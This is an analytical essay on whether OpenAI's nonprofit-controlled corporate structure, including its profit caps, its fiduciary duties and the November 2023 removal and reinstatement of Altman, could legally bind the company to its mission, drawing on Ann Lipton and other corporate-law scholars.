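# Ann M. Lipton on whether OpenAI's nonprofit-controlled structure can bind it to its mission

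## How OpenAI put a charity in control of a business

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity is still at the top of its corporate structure. From 2019 to October 2025 that charity, OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit), controlled a for-profit business that took billions of dollars from outside investors, who accepted a cap on their returns and had no seats on the board. The nonprofit's directors were responsible for pursuing its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, benefits all of humanity.

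Ann M. Lipton is one of the corporate law scholars reporters have asked about this arrangement. Lipton took up a chair in business law at the University of Colorado in August 2025, after a decade at Tulane and an earlier career litigating for investors in New York. Lipton's field covers corporate governance, corporations' relations with investors, and their role in society, according to Colorado Law's *Ann Lipton* page. Lipton also writes for the Business Law Prof Blog and hosts the podcast *Shareholder Primacy* with Mike Levin, an activist investor. The CV that Colorado Law posts lists press comments on OpenAI from November 2023 onward but no article on the company, so the longer legal arguments about it come mostly from other people.

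In February 2025 Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a competitor, led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. Lipton said in The Irish Times' *Elon Musk-led consortium offers $100bn to take control of OpenAI* (2025) that OpenAI did not have to sell, because the nonprofit was in control and had "obligations as a non-profit to pursue its mission". In May, in Sherwood News' *Who's the real winner when OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation?*, Lipton said that the company could keep raising money only if it was going to show "a hefty return", and that this held "no matter what form they pick". The two remarks are in tension, but both can be true, since the first concerns the directors' legal duties and the second their financial constraints.

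Can a legal form hold an AI company to a safety mission when the company needs investors' money? Some scholars are pessimistic. The *Harvard Law Review*'s survey *Artificial Intelligence* borrows the term "amoral drift" from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who predict that market pressure slowly destroys a company's social mission. In *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, the law professor Darryll Jones (2025) argues that the lion will lie down with the lamb only until food runs short, and that for OpenAI the food was capital. To judge whether they are right, one needs a few basic ideas about the legal structure OpenAI's lawyers built.

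### Nonprofits, fiduciary duty and LLCs

A nonprofit corporation has directors but no owners. It may make a great deal of money (Jones points to Harvard), but it may not pay its profits to the people who control it. Lawyers call this the non-distribution constraint. The usual rationale is that donors cannot easily check what a charity does with their gifts, and the rule removes the most obvious reason to divert them. But the rule also prevents a charity from raising money as startups do, by selling shares in its future profits, though it can still accept donations and take out loans.

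It can, however, control a separate business that sells them. By Jones's account, American tax authorities accepted this only in 1998, after sustained pressure from nonprofit hospitals that needed private capital. A charity may now form a joint venture with investors and let it pay them profits, provided the charity can keep the venture working for the public benefit. OpenAI's arrangement therefore had a fairly ordinary precedent in hospital finance and was new only in the amount of money involved.

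A fiduciary duty is the legal duty to act with care and loyalty when managing something for other people or for a stated purpose. Directors of an ordinary business corporation owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. Lipton told Sherwood News that their obligation is "to always put shareholders first". A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their loyalty to the charitable purpose stated in its founding document. Otherwise the law treats the two kinds of director much the same, at least in Delaware, where OpenAI and most large American companies have their legal home. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) notes that Delaware courts judge nonprofit directors by standards they developed in for-profit cases.

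The third idea is the limited liability company, or LLC. It shields its investors from the firm's debts, as a corporation does, but it rests mainly on a contract called the operating agreement. Delaware law fixes much of what a corporation's directors owe, and its founders cannot simply remove the duty of loyalty, though an LLC's founders can. Lipton told Sherwood News that in an LLC "there are no fiduciary obligations of any kind" on the people in charge. That is too strong as a general statement about Delaware, where managers owe these duties unless the agreement says otherwise, but it fairly describes what an LLC permits.

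That freedom was important to OpenAI because its nonprofit wanted to run a business with investors without owing them a duty to make them rich. The operating agreement explicitly put the mission ahead of profit. Jones argues that tax law left little choice, because a charity may team up with profit-seekers only if they agree that it owes them none of the usual duties to enrich a partner or shareholder.

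### Why the nonprofit went looking for investors

The founders had collectively pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI says only about $130 million of it arrived, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Meanwhile, the work became more expensive. When the company announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, TechCrunch quoted it as saying that it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing, on staff and on building AI supercomputers.

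Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the same explanation four years later in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023). He said that in one sense it would be preferable for OpenAI to remain a pure nonprofit until its mission was complete, but that data centers cost too much. In his account, the investors are something like lenders earning very generous interest, and the company becomes a nonprofit again once it has paid what it owes them and its employees.

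OpenAI was also at a disadvantage in hiring researchers, because a charity cannot offer stock and some of its competitors could. OpenAI said in its announcement that the new subsidiary would let it attract people with "startup-like equity".

As a further cause, Jones says that success dried up donations because people who might have given to OpenAI put their money into its for-profit rivals. That is plausible for the years after ChatGPT but less so for 2019, more than three years before its release, and Jones offers no evidence about particular donors. The simpler account in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), by the nonprofit-law scholars Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, is enough. The board decided that gifts and grants would not achieve the charity's purpose, so it built a structure that could take private investment. The three scholars insist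 that the business existed to advance the charity's purposes, and they complain that press coverage tended to treat OpenAI as one more technology giant.

OpenAI could have chosen a more conventional structure in 2019. Delaware had offered the public benefit corporation (PBC) for nearly six years. A PBC is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected by its conduct. OpenAI said at the time that no existing structure that it knew of struck the right balance. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* points out the irony that by December 2024 the company was arguing that it needed a PBC.

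### From the board down to Microsoft

Jones reprints the company's organization chart, which has the nonprofit's board of directors at the top. Nobody outside the board elected it, and under bylaws from January 2016 a majority of the directors could add or remove members. The Economist called the board "answerable only to itself". By November 2023 it had six members, three of them co-founders (Sutskever, Greg Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman) and three from outside the company.

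The nonprofit managed the business through OpenAI GP LLC, which it wholly owned. "GP" stands for general partner, the partner who runs a limited partnership, and the 2019 subsidiary was at first a partnership called OpenAI LP. The design depended on investors owning no part of OpenAI GP LLC, because that company controlled everything beneath it.

Beneath it were two more companies. The nonprofit, the employees and most of the investors had stakes in a holding company, which was the majority owner of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit operating company at the bottom of the chart. Microsoft had a direct interest in the operating company, labeled on the chart as a "minority economic interest."

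In most companies, investors who buy more shares get more votes. OpenAI's structure separated the right to profits from control. Profits could go from the operating company to Microsoft, and through the holding company to employees and other investors, while the board exercised control through OpenAI GP LLC. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by November 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, but had no seat on the board. The Economist called Microsoft OpenAI's biggest shareholder, which is natural shorthand but misleading, since shareholders normally vote for directors, whereas Microsoft had a right to a share of profits.

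The investors had also agreed to some unusual terms. According to The Economist, the company could reinvest all of its profits until it had created AGI, so an investor might wait a long time to see any money. The license held by Microsoft, the largest backer, covered only technology short of AGI. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had created AGI, so on paper it could end Microsoft's access to new technology by making that decision.

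The chart is a simplification. Engadget found at least 11 Delaware companies registered to OpenAI and quotes a lawsuit in which a group of authors called the structure "a tangled thicket of interlocking entities".

### What the profit cap was worth

The cap was meant to settle who would get the money if OpenAI made far more than expected. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

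An investor who put in $1 billion on those terms could receive at most $100 billion. If the stake earned $60 billion over its life, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would receive nothing from it. If it earned $150 billion, the investor would keep $100 billion and the nonprofit would receive $50 billion. If it earned $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $900 billion.

So the cap would limit returns only if the company became one of the most profitable in history. TechCrunch reported in 2019 that some people thought the structure was "limited" in name only. When Engadget asked why OpenAI now wanted to remove the cap, Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, said a return of 100 times is so exceptional that the idea of such a cap putting investors off "seems rich to me".

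The answer to TechCrunch's skeptics depends on taking OpenAI's ambitions seriously. OpenAI said in 2019 that if it succeeded, it expected to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. The cap was a bet on that kind of success. If AGI came to replace much of human labor, $100 billion would be a small share of the value created, and a rule that sent the remainder to a charity would be extremely important. The rule would have little effect if AGI turned out to be merely a good business.

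The cap of 100 times applied only to the first round. OpenAI said it expected lower multiples for later investors, and Microsoft's reported terms fit with that. In a January *Fortune* newsletter, Alan Murray (2023) put the limit on Microsoft's earnings at around $100 billion, after which the technology would revert to the nonprofit. That is slightly under eight times Microsoft's $13 billion investment, although this is a rough estimate because Microsoft invested in stages and the terms may have differed between them. A successful technology company might reach a cap of eight times, but it is harder to be confident that one could reach a cap of 100.

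The Economist and Engadget both describe a later rule change that would raise the cap by 20% a year, starting in 2025. If the increases compound, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 207 times after four years, and the investor with $1 billion in the company could receive about $207 billion. In the example above, where the stake earned $150 billion, the nonprofit's $50 billion would then go to the investor instead.

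Because the cap compounds at 20% a year, an investor who is below it and whose total return grows more slowly than that never reaches it. Few investments grow that fast for long, so over a couple of decades these increases would have turned a high cap into almost no cap.

Engadget presents the change as a reversal of the promise that multiples would come down. That may be a little unfair, since later investors could start from a lower multiple and still see it grow each year. Still, the change favored investors. The caps could have risen at most once under the rule before OpenAI abolished them.

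Altman, Musk and others founded the nonprofit in December 2015, and in March 2019 it announced the capped-profit subsidiary. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within days after nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the operating company was replaced on October 28, 2025 by OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock and no caps. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of that stock and appoints the new company's board.

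## Whose interests OpenAI's directors had to serve

Lipton's brief comments to the press, taken together, outline whose interests OpenAI's directors had to serve. An ordinary corporation's directors must put shareholders first, but OpenAI's directors ran a nonprofit that had to pursue its mission. The business beneath it was an LLC, which Lipton sees as carrying no fiduciary duties at all. If all of this is right, OpenAI's directors owed no duty of loyalty to its investors, even though the investors had a claim on its profits.

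Scholars who have written about the company at greater length mostly agree. Jesse Fried, a corporate law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, worry mainly about what such arrangements do to investors. Yet Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, find that OpenAI's directors appear to have had no obligation except to carry out the nonprofit's mission, and that no fiduciary duty stopped them from harming investors. (They thank Lipton, among many others, for comments, which does not mean that Lipton agrees with them.)

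Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". This is legally imprecise, since humanity cannot sue. The directors' legal duty was to the purpose OpenAI had written into the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, the founding document a corporation files with the state.

### The charitable purpose and *Oberly v. Kirby*

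The core of the charity's purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Under the fuller wording, the charity may do this by "conducting and/or funding" AI research. It may also work on developing and distributing the technology safely, on its effects on society, and on related education and policy. Fried and Reiter report that the new for-profit company now shares this wording.

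This text mentions neither investors nor OpenAI's own success. Because the charity may fund research instead of conducting it, its directors could in principle pursue the purpose by paying other people to do the work. OpenAI had once publicly described its mission as "unconstrained by the need to generate financial return", and Fried and Reiter note that it dropped the phrase in 2019, when it created the for-profit subsidiary. Dropping it was honest, since the business now needed to earn money, but did not amount to promising anyone a profit.

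The leading Delaware case on the duties of a charity's directors is *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 state supreme court decision in a dispute over a charitable foundation. Foley & Lardner cite it to show that for-profit standards apply, which helps directors because those standards are forgiving. But lawyers also cite the court's holding that people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", because its founders created it for a limited purpose and not for business in general.

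The two are consistent if one separates how closely a judge examines a decision from the purpose the decision must serve. A software company's directors may move it into real estate if they decide there is more money in it. A charity's directors cannot change its purpose so freely, however carefully they deliberate. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), the nonprofit may abandon its purposes only under specific conditions.

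### What investors agreed to

OpenAI's lawyers used the operating agreement to ensure that the nonprofit's directors would not also owe loyalty to investors. Delaware law allows such an agreement to remove fiduciary duties, but not the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. Under this narrow rule, courts fill a gap in a contract with a term the parties would clearly have agreed to if they had thought of it. The covenant prevents one side from exploiting the gap to deprive the other of what it bargained for, but it does not make anyone a fiduciary.

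Under OpenAI's clause, the company's duty to the mission and the principles in the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain (2025), a group opposed to OpenAI's first restructuring plan, quoted the clause in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The signers included a former OpenAI employee and Michael Dorff, the UCLA scholar who doubted that the profit cap deterred investors.

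OpenAI also warned investors, in a passage Fried and Reiter reproduce, that they could lose their capital and see no return. It said they would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". After such an unusual warning, investors who put in billions of dollars would find it difficult to argue that they expected the directors to put returns first.

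Employees who held a stake in the business agreed to similar terms. They held units in a related company governed by OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), whose cover carries the mission clause in large type. According to the cover notice, the company "may never make a profit" and may reinvest all of its cash flow "without any obligation to the Members".

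Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI used the operating agreement to change the business's fiduciary duties to match the nonprofit's. This differs slightly from Lipton's description of an LLC as a form without fiduciary duties, since a company can redirect a duty without abolishing it. The difference matters little to investors, who have no claim to the directors' loyalty in either case. It could have mattered more for the mission, because without any duties inside the LLC, only the nonprofit's own obligations would have tied the business to its purpose.

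In practice those obligations were probably enough, because the nonprofit's board managed the business through a company it wholly owned. The board's members remained directors of a charity when they made decisions about ChatGPT. The letter's signers therefore treat the nonprofit's full management control as the other part of what made the mission legally binding.

All of these readings are somewhat tentative because the operating agreement was never public, and outside scholars have had to work from passages that OpenAI published or someone leaked.

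### The tax rule on control

Federal tax law pushed in the same direction, Jones argues. An article on OpenAI in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, explains that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) applies a control test when a charity goes into business with investors. In theory, people with no financial interest will generally put the charity's mission first, even when the charity is deeply involved with for-profit partners. The test therefore depends on who makes the decisions, and officials do very little to review the decisions themselves.

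According to ProMarket, this is why OpenAI's lawyers gave the nonprofit's independent directors unambiguous control of the for-profit companies. Fried and Reiter add that only a minority of the board could have any financial interest in the business.

Eldar and Orberg (2026) argue in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* that the law is far too lax here. American law strictly limits private foundations but lets other nonprofits control businesses with few safeguards against outside investors' influence. Eldar and Orberg would have the law focus less on whether a board is independent of donors and founders, and more on whether it is independent of investors in the subsidiary.

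They have a point, since a director who owns no shares can still depend on investors. If the charity needs a few billion dollars more to pursue its purpose, its directors have a charitable reason to care what investors think, and the control test would not detect that dependence.

### Did the directors owe investors anything?

In November 2023, when OpenAI's board was under pressure to take Altman back as chief executive, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused the directors of violating their fiduciary duties. According to Fried and Reiter, he told the board that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission.

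The director had the stronger legal argument, though perhaps not by as much as it first appears. The charity's purpose is to make AGI go well for humanity, and OpenAI's survival is only a means to that. But under *Oberly v. Kirby* the directors also had to protect the charity's assets, and the business was by far the most valuable of these. Directors who let it collapse would have needed a reason connected to the mission. Kwon's argument therefore works against a board that was careless with the company, but not against one that honestly concluded humanity would be better off without it.

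Tong, Hu and Godoy's *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*, published by Reuters, reported that investors were taking legal advice at the time. Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thought they would have a "weak case" and said that the use of an LLC might insulate the directors further. Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut said there was "nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor". Both were commenting within days of the dismissal on a company whose main contract was private, but the details of the operating agreement that have since come out support them.

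The best case for the investors starts from Delaware's default rule that an LLC's managers owe fiduciary duties, which courts treat as removed only if the agreement's wording is clear. OpenAI's clause ranks the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit". A lower-ranked obligation still exists, so one could argue that investors came first whenever the mission was not at stake.

The problem with this argument is that, elsewhere in the notice, the company disclaims any obligation to make a profit. At most, it seems, investors could claim that the directors had a duty not to cheat them. If a director had steered a contract to a firm that the director owned, the mission clause would have been no defense, and investors might have had a fiduciary claim. Fried and Reiter similarly concede in a footnote that the directors may have owed duties to the firm and indirectly to its investors, but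 they say any such duties did not prevent the directors from putting the mission ahead of profits.

A company has to keep its contractual promises whomever its directors serve. If OpenAI's board thought a model was dangerous and refused to release it, giving up $10 billion in earnings, investors would have no contract claim, because OpenAI had not promised to release the model. But if the company paid out profits and left out an investor who was entitled to a share, that investor could sue for breach of contract, even if the money had gone to a good cause.

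Investors with enough bargaining power could therefore obtain by contract some of what fiduciary law did not give them. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 got OpenAI to agree to complete a for-profit conversion within two years. If it missed the deadline, they could ask for their money back. The directors still owed these investors no duty of loyalty, but they now had to consider that OpenAI might have to repay the $6.6 billion.

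Employees' contracts were much less favorable. Under the Aestas agreement, a departing member had 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the company. A member who did not sign would lose all their units, and with them any share in future profits.

### Is the purpose too broad to bind anyone?

So the directors had to serve the purpose, but a purpose of benefiting all of humanity may permit nearly anything. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a mission this broad could presumably cover any number of activities, investments and structures. A board could say that it was benefiting humanity by building AGI quickly so that a careful company gets there first. It could say the same if it slowed down, merged with a competitor, gave its research away or closed the company.

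OpenAI's conduct lends some support to the objection. In 2023 Altman told Congress that the company's governance safeguards were important to its mission. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its structure would have to change, again citing its mission.

The business judgment rule makes the problem worse. Under it, courts presume that directors decided properly if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision and acted in good faith. Since *Oberly v. Kirby* applies for-profit standards to charities, OpenAI's directors could expect the same deference. "You can fire visionary founders," Weitzel told Reuters. Tong and colleagues add that the law gives companies wide latitude to make decisions that backfire, citing Apple, which fired Steve Jobs in the 1980s and brought him back about a decade later.

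This deference is easier to accept in a normal company, because shareholders can vote out directors whose judgment they dislike, and can usually tell from a falling share price when to consider it. Nobody outside OpenAI's board could vote on its members, and benefit to humanity has no equivalent of a share price. Fried and Reiter call such directors "agents without principals" and argue that the goal is too open-ended for a company to design incentives that would make them pursue it well.

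Most critics expect directors in this position to do too little and give way to investors. Fried and Reiter think directors may also do too much, and damage both the investors and the mission. Both fears are reasonable, because if almost any decision can count as serving humanity, the law will rarely correct a board that is too timid or too bold.

The purpose did have some content, however, because the mission clause also covered the principles in the Charter. At least one of those is fairly specific. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Lawfare article adds that courts in California and Delaware may look at outside evidence when people dispute whether an organization has kept to its founding document. It cites a 2019 podcast in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said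 that their "goal isn't to be the ones to build it". A board that treated building AGI first as the charity's whole purpose might have to explain that remark, though it seems very unlikely that a judge would overrule a board because of it.

The purpose constrains directors most when they stand to gain personally. A charity cannot exist to enrich the people who run it, and the business judgment rule protects only directors with no personal stake in the decision. If the board approves the early release of a product because the directors believe the revenue will pay for safety research, a court will almost certainly leave the decision alone, even if it turns out badly. If a director approves the release because it will enrich a company that the director owns, the rule no longer protects that director, even though the charity's purpose is just as broad, and the director may have to show that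 the deal was fair to the charity.

This answers the charge that the duty was meaningless. It does much less for people who worry about self-deception rather than theft. They fear that well-meaning directors who need money will gradually persuade themselves that what is good for the business is good for humanity. A court could catch this only if it could tell a sincere belief from a convenient one, and Fried and Reiter remark that people's real motives are often hidden, "sometimes even from themselves". In their CLS Blue Sky Blog article, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz conclude that protecting the charity's purposes depends on how board members exercise their duties. Because the purpose is so broad, much depends on the character of a few people and how much pressure they can withstand.

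## Whether the board's legal power held in November 2023

At noon on Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors told Sam Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board, though nobody had outvoted them or taken them to court. This is the most severe test the nonprofit's control has faced, although people still disagree about what it tested.

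### Five days

The four were chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three directors from outside the company. Fried and Reiter identify the outsiders as Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at RAND; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who chaired the board but did not know about the meeting. The four also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company.

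The directors had the authority to do all this. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) notes that the law makes a company's board, not its chief executive, responsible for it. The directors also didn't have to consult investors. According to Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before the public did.

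In its public statement, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that it no longer had confidence in him, but it gave no examples.

Microsoft pressed privately for Altman's return, the venture firm Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned for it, and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board. On November 19, the directors refused to reinstate him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer they had made interim chief executive, wanted to rehire Altman, so they replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch. They told staff in a memo that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission".

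Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI should come to Microsoft. On Monday 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, by Fried and Reiter's count, signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Confino puts the staff at roughly 750, but more than nine in ten signed by either figure. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

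The employees also had money at stake in a pending sale of their shares. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz point out in their CLS Blue Sky Blog article that staff had an interest in selling at a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. Few buyers would have bought at that valuation if the company had lost its chief executive and most of its researchers.

The board gave in on November 22 and reinstated Altman as chief executive, though he did not return as a director until March 2024. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined. Microsoft gained the right to send a board observer.

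The board's legal power held throughout. Godoy (2023), in *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes*, reported that Nadella had no way to force a change. Only directors could remove directors, so the board could not be replaced without its agreement. A speaker in Chicago Booth's podcast episode *Profit or Purpose?* says the affair showed that the board was "toothless". That goes a little too far, since the board dismissed the head of one of the world's most valuable startups without asking anyone, though it could not make the dismissal last.

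According to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), a future nonprofit board could in theory fire Altman again, but he has made this extremely unlikely by bringing the board much more tightly under his control.

### Safety or trust?

It is unclear whether the directors were using their power to put the mission ahead of profit. Fried and Reiter cite press reports that some of them thought Altman was commercializing products too fast, and that he had clashed with Toner over a paper she co-wrote, which criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. But according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, led to the decision.

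Toner's account is fairly close to the review's. In a May 2024 interview reported by Fortune (2024), she said that Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation for whatever worried the board, and that after years of this, all four directors decided they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

The directors were not refusing to release a dangerous product, but their distrust of the chief executive still mattered for safety. Outside directors learn about a model's dangers largely from the people who run the company, so a board that cannot believe its chief executive cannot judge safety. This board found out about ChatGPT's release only after it had happened. If the directors had been refusing to release a dangerous product, they would have had something concrete to tell the staff, and more of the staff might have sided with them, though nobody has yet tested that case.

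### Leverage without votes

Lipton does not seem to have published an explanation of why the board gave way. The nearest thing is a comment on the lawsuit Elon Musk brought against OpenAI a few months later. Zahn (2024) reported in *Elon Musk sues OpenAI. Some legal experts cast doubt on the case* that Lipton called the suit "sour grapes" and "an argument that Altman hasn't managed the various entities as Musk would prefer".

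Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that legal control of a startup is only one kind of control, and often not the most important. Venture investors pay in stages, so they can threaten to withhold the next payment, and other investors will wonder why if they do. A technology company that supplies computing power can threaten to stop supplying it. And some founders matter so much to staff and investors that a startup is nearly worthless without them. OpenAI's board faced all three kinds of pressure, because the company relied on Microsoft for money and computing power and its staff backed Altman.

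Weiss uses an example to show why even a more principled board might not have held out. Suppose a board cares only about society's interests, and its company has a product that would be worth 5 to society if released today, or 15 with an added safety feature. The company's only investor threatens to shut it down unless it releases the product immediately, and a closed company is worth 0. Without the threat, the board would add the feature. Under the threat, it releases the product without the feature because 5 is better than 0, and society loses 10.

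If the product is harmful without the feature (worth -5) but would be worth 5 with it, the board lets the company close and society loses the 5. The threat is harmless only when the product is so bad that even the feature would not make it beneficial. A board that never gave in would have to care only about reducing risk, which Weiss thinks would also be bad for society.

In November 2023, the board's alternative to reinstating Altman was arguably worse for the mission than OpenAI closing. The mission might have allowed the directors to let the company die, but if they had held out, most of the researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft. Microsoft had no obligation to the mission and, as Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* pointed out, had a perpetual license to OpenAI's work. Directors who distrusted Altman could sincerely have preferred having him at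 OpenAI, under a nonprofit, to having him at Microsoft with the same people and no nonprofit.

The order of events fits Weiss's account fairly well. The investors' pressure had failed by Sunday night, but the board gave in within two days of the employees' letter. This suggests that pressure from the employees mattered more than pressure from the investors, although the two are hard to separate because Microsoft's offer of jobs made the employees' threat to leave believable.

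### Whether the mission had already worn away

The gradual "amoral drift" that Hart and Zingales predict might explain the same events. The *Harvard Law Review*'s survey *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* attributes Altman's return to Microsoft and an "irreplaceable labor force", and treats it as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its first commitments. Employees paid in equity are central to the argument. According to Fried and Reiter, the survey calls them "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the social mission, and it concludes that drift may be "inevitable".

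On this view, the board began to lose in 2019, when OpenAI started offering its staff equity. Each offer was sensible, but together they gave the workforce a large financial interest in the company's growth. A better-drafted charter would not have helped, because if OpenAI had paid less, competitors without such a charter could always have outbid it for staff. Lévesque (2026) compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Coming Soon* and similarly concludes that their structures "cannot withstand financial pressure". Lipton also doubts that any choice of legal form would free OpenAI from investors' demands.

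But five days are poor evidence about drift from the mission, which takes years. The pending share sale gave employees a financial motive, but we can't tell from their signatures whether they acted on it. Some may have thought that a board that wouldn't explain itself was wrecking both the company and the mission. The directors clearly hadn't drifted very far, since they were willing to risk all the investors' money.

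Later events support the argument better. Fried and Reiter report that OpenAI moved to abandon its profit caps at least partly because the Japanese investor SoftBank made new funding conditional on the change. In that case, the market pressure was explicit and there was no accompanying dispute over anyone's honesty.

### Did the board just handle it badly?

Perhaps the directors had a workable power and wasted it. They made a serious accusation to the staff without giving evidence, and they surprised the one company that could hire the whole staff. They chose an interim chief executive who turned out to want Altman back, and then they lost Sutskever, whose vote had given them their majority. Toner's account makes this look worse, because if Altman had misled the board for years, it must have had examples to give.

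Outside observers made similar points. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, noted in *OpenAI and the Value of Governance* (2023) the damage a board can do without a broad range of relevant experience. In *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance*, Trautman and Foster (2025) objected to "unclear accusations" and to a decision that risked losing hundreds of skilled employees.

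The directors can defend their decision not to consult Microsoft or the senior managers first, since Altman might have heard about it and rallied the same people before the vote. They probably could not have acted at all without secrecy, but that does not explain why they stayed so vague after the announcement, when they no longer had a secret to keep.

The events cannot settle whether leverage or clumsiness decided the outcome. To tell, we would need to see whether a board that made its case well would still lose. I can't prove it, but the evidence suggests that both mattered. Poor handling goes a long way to explain why so many people signed the letter, and leverage explains why the board could not recover once they had. The episode does show that a majority of board seats is not enough by itself. It also counts against the simplest view of money's influence, that investors get what they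 want as soon as they ask.

In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies must not govern themselves. As former directors, they have a reason to blame the structure rather than their own use of it. But they also saw the pressure more closely than anyone who has written about it since, and it must have been unpleasant to say publicly that a safeguard they had been part of did not work.

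### Directors who do too much

All of these explanations assume that the board was too weak, but Fried and Reiter think it was also dangerously strong. They call directors like OpenAI's "self-appointed mission guardians" and refer to harm to both the investors and the mission as "double trouble".

Their other example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the license of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the fight that followed, and in 2022 it gave the licensee what it needed to go on selling the ice cream permanently. The directors got the opposite of what they wanted. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

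Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out the investors and still left Altman in charge. Most of the directors were gone, and Sutskever and Murati, reputedly among the more safety-minded people at the company, later left to start competitors. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors accountable to people with money at risk would have let this happen.

The first half of the charge is hard to deny, but the second has weaker support. Sutskever and Murati had both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and they might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter say only that the dismissal "may well have caused, or at least accelerated" their exits. Two companies are also very few to generalize from, especially when one is an ice cream company whose directors had much narrower powers.

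At Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, an independent trust chooses a majority of the directors, but a super-majority of stockholders can remove the guardians. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and think the risk of double trouble can explain it. They admit that guardians whom investors can dismiss are less able to protect anyone else. OpenAI's investors had no such switch in 2023, yet most of the guardians were gone in five days, after a staff revolt that a formal switch would have made unnecessary.

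Now that Anthropic has gone public, its founders keep 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, Stokel-Walker reports. If Anthropic's switch still depends on an ordinary count of votes, outside investors could not use it without the founders' consent.

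## Who can enforce the mission, and who can rewrite it

In 2023 OpenAI's staff got the board's decision reversed without a vote or a lawsuit. Someone who thinks the directors have betrayed the mission lacks that leverage and would normally have to sue. But American law gives almost nobody standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim) to enforce a charity's purpose.

### The officials who represent humanity

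The main exception is the state attorney general, who represents a charity's beneficiaries because they are usually too numerous and too vaguely defined to sue. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are "all of humanity", so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents everyone. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also has authority because OpenAI does business and holds charitable assets there.

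These officials also have a say when a charity wants to change its purpose. According to ProMarket, a court must authorize the change, at least for assets already devoted to the old purpose, and the attorney general is a "necessary party" to the case. So OpenAI's directors can't rewrite the mission by themselves.

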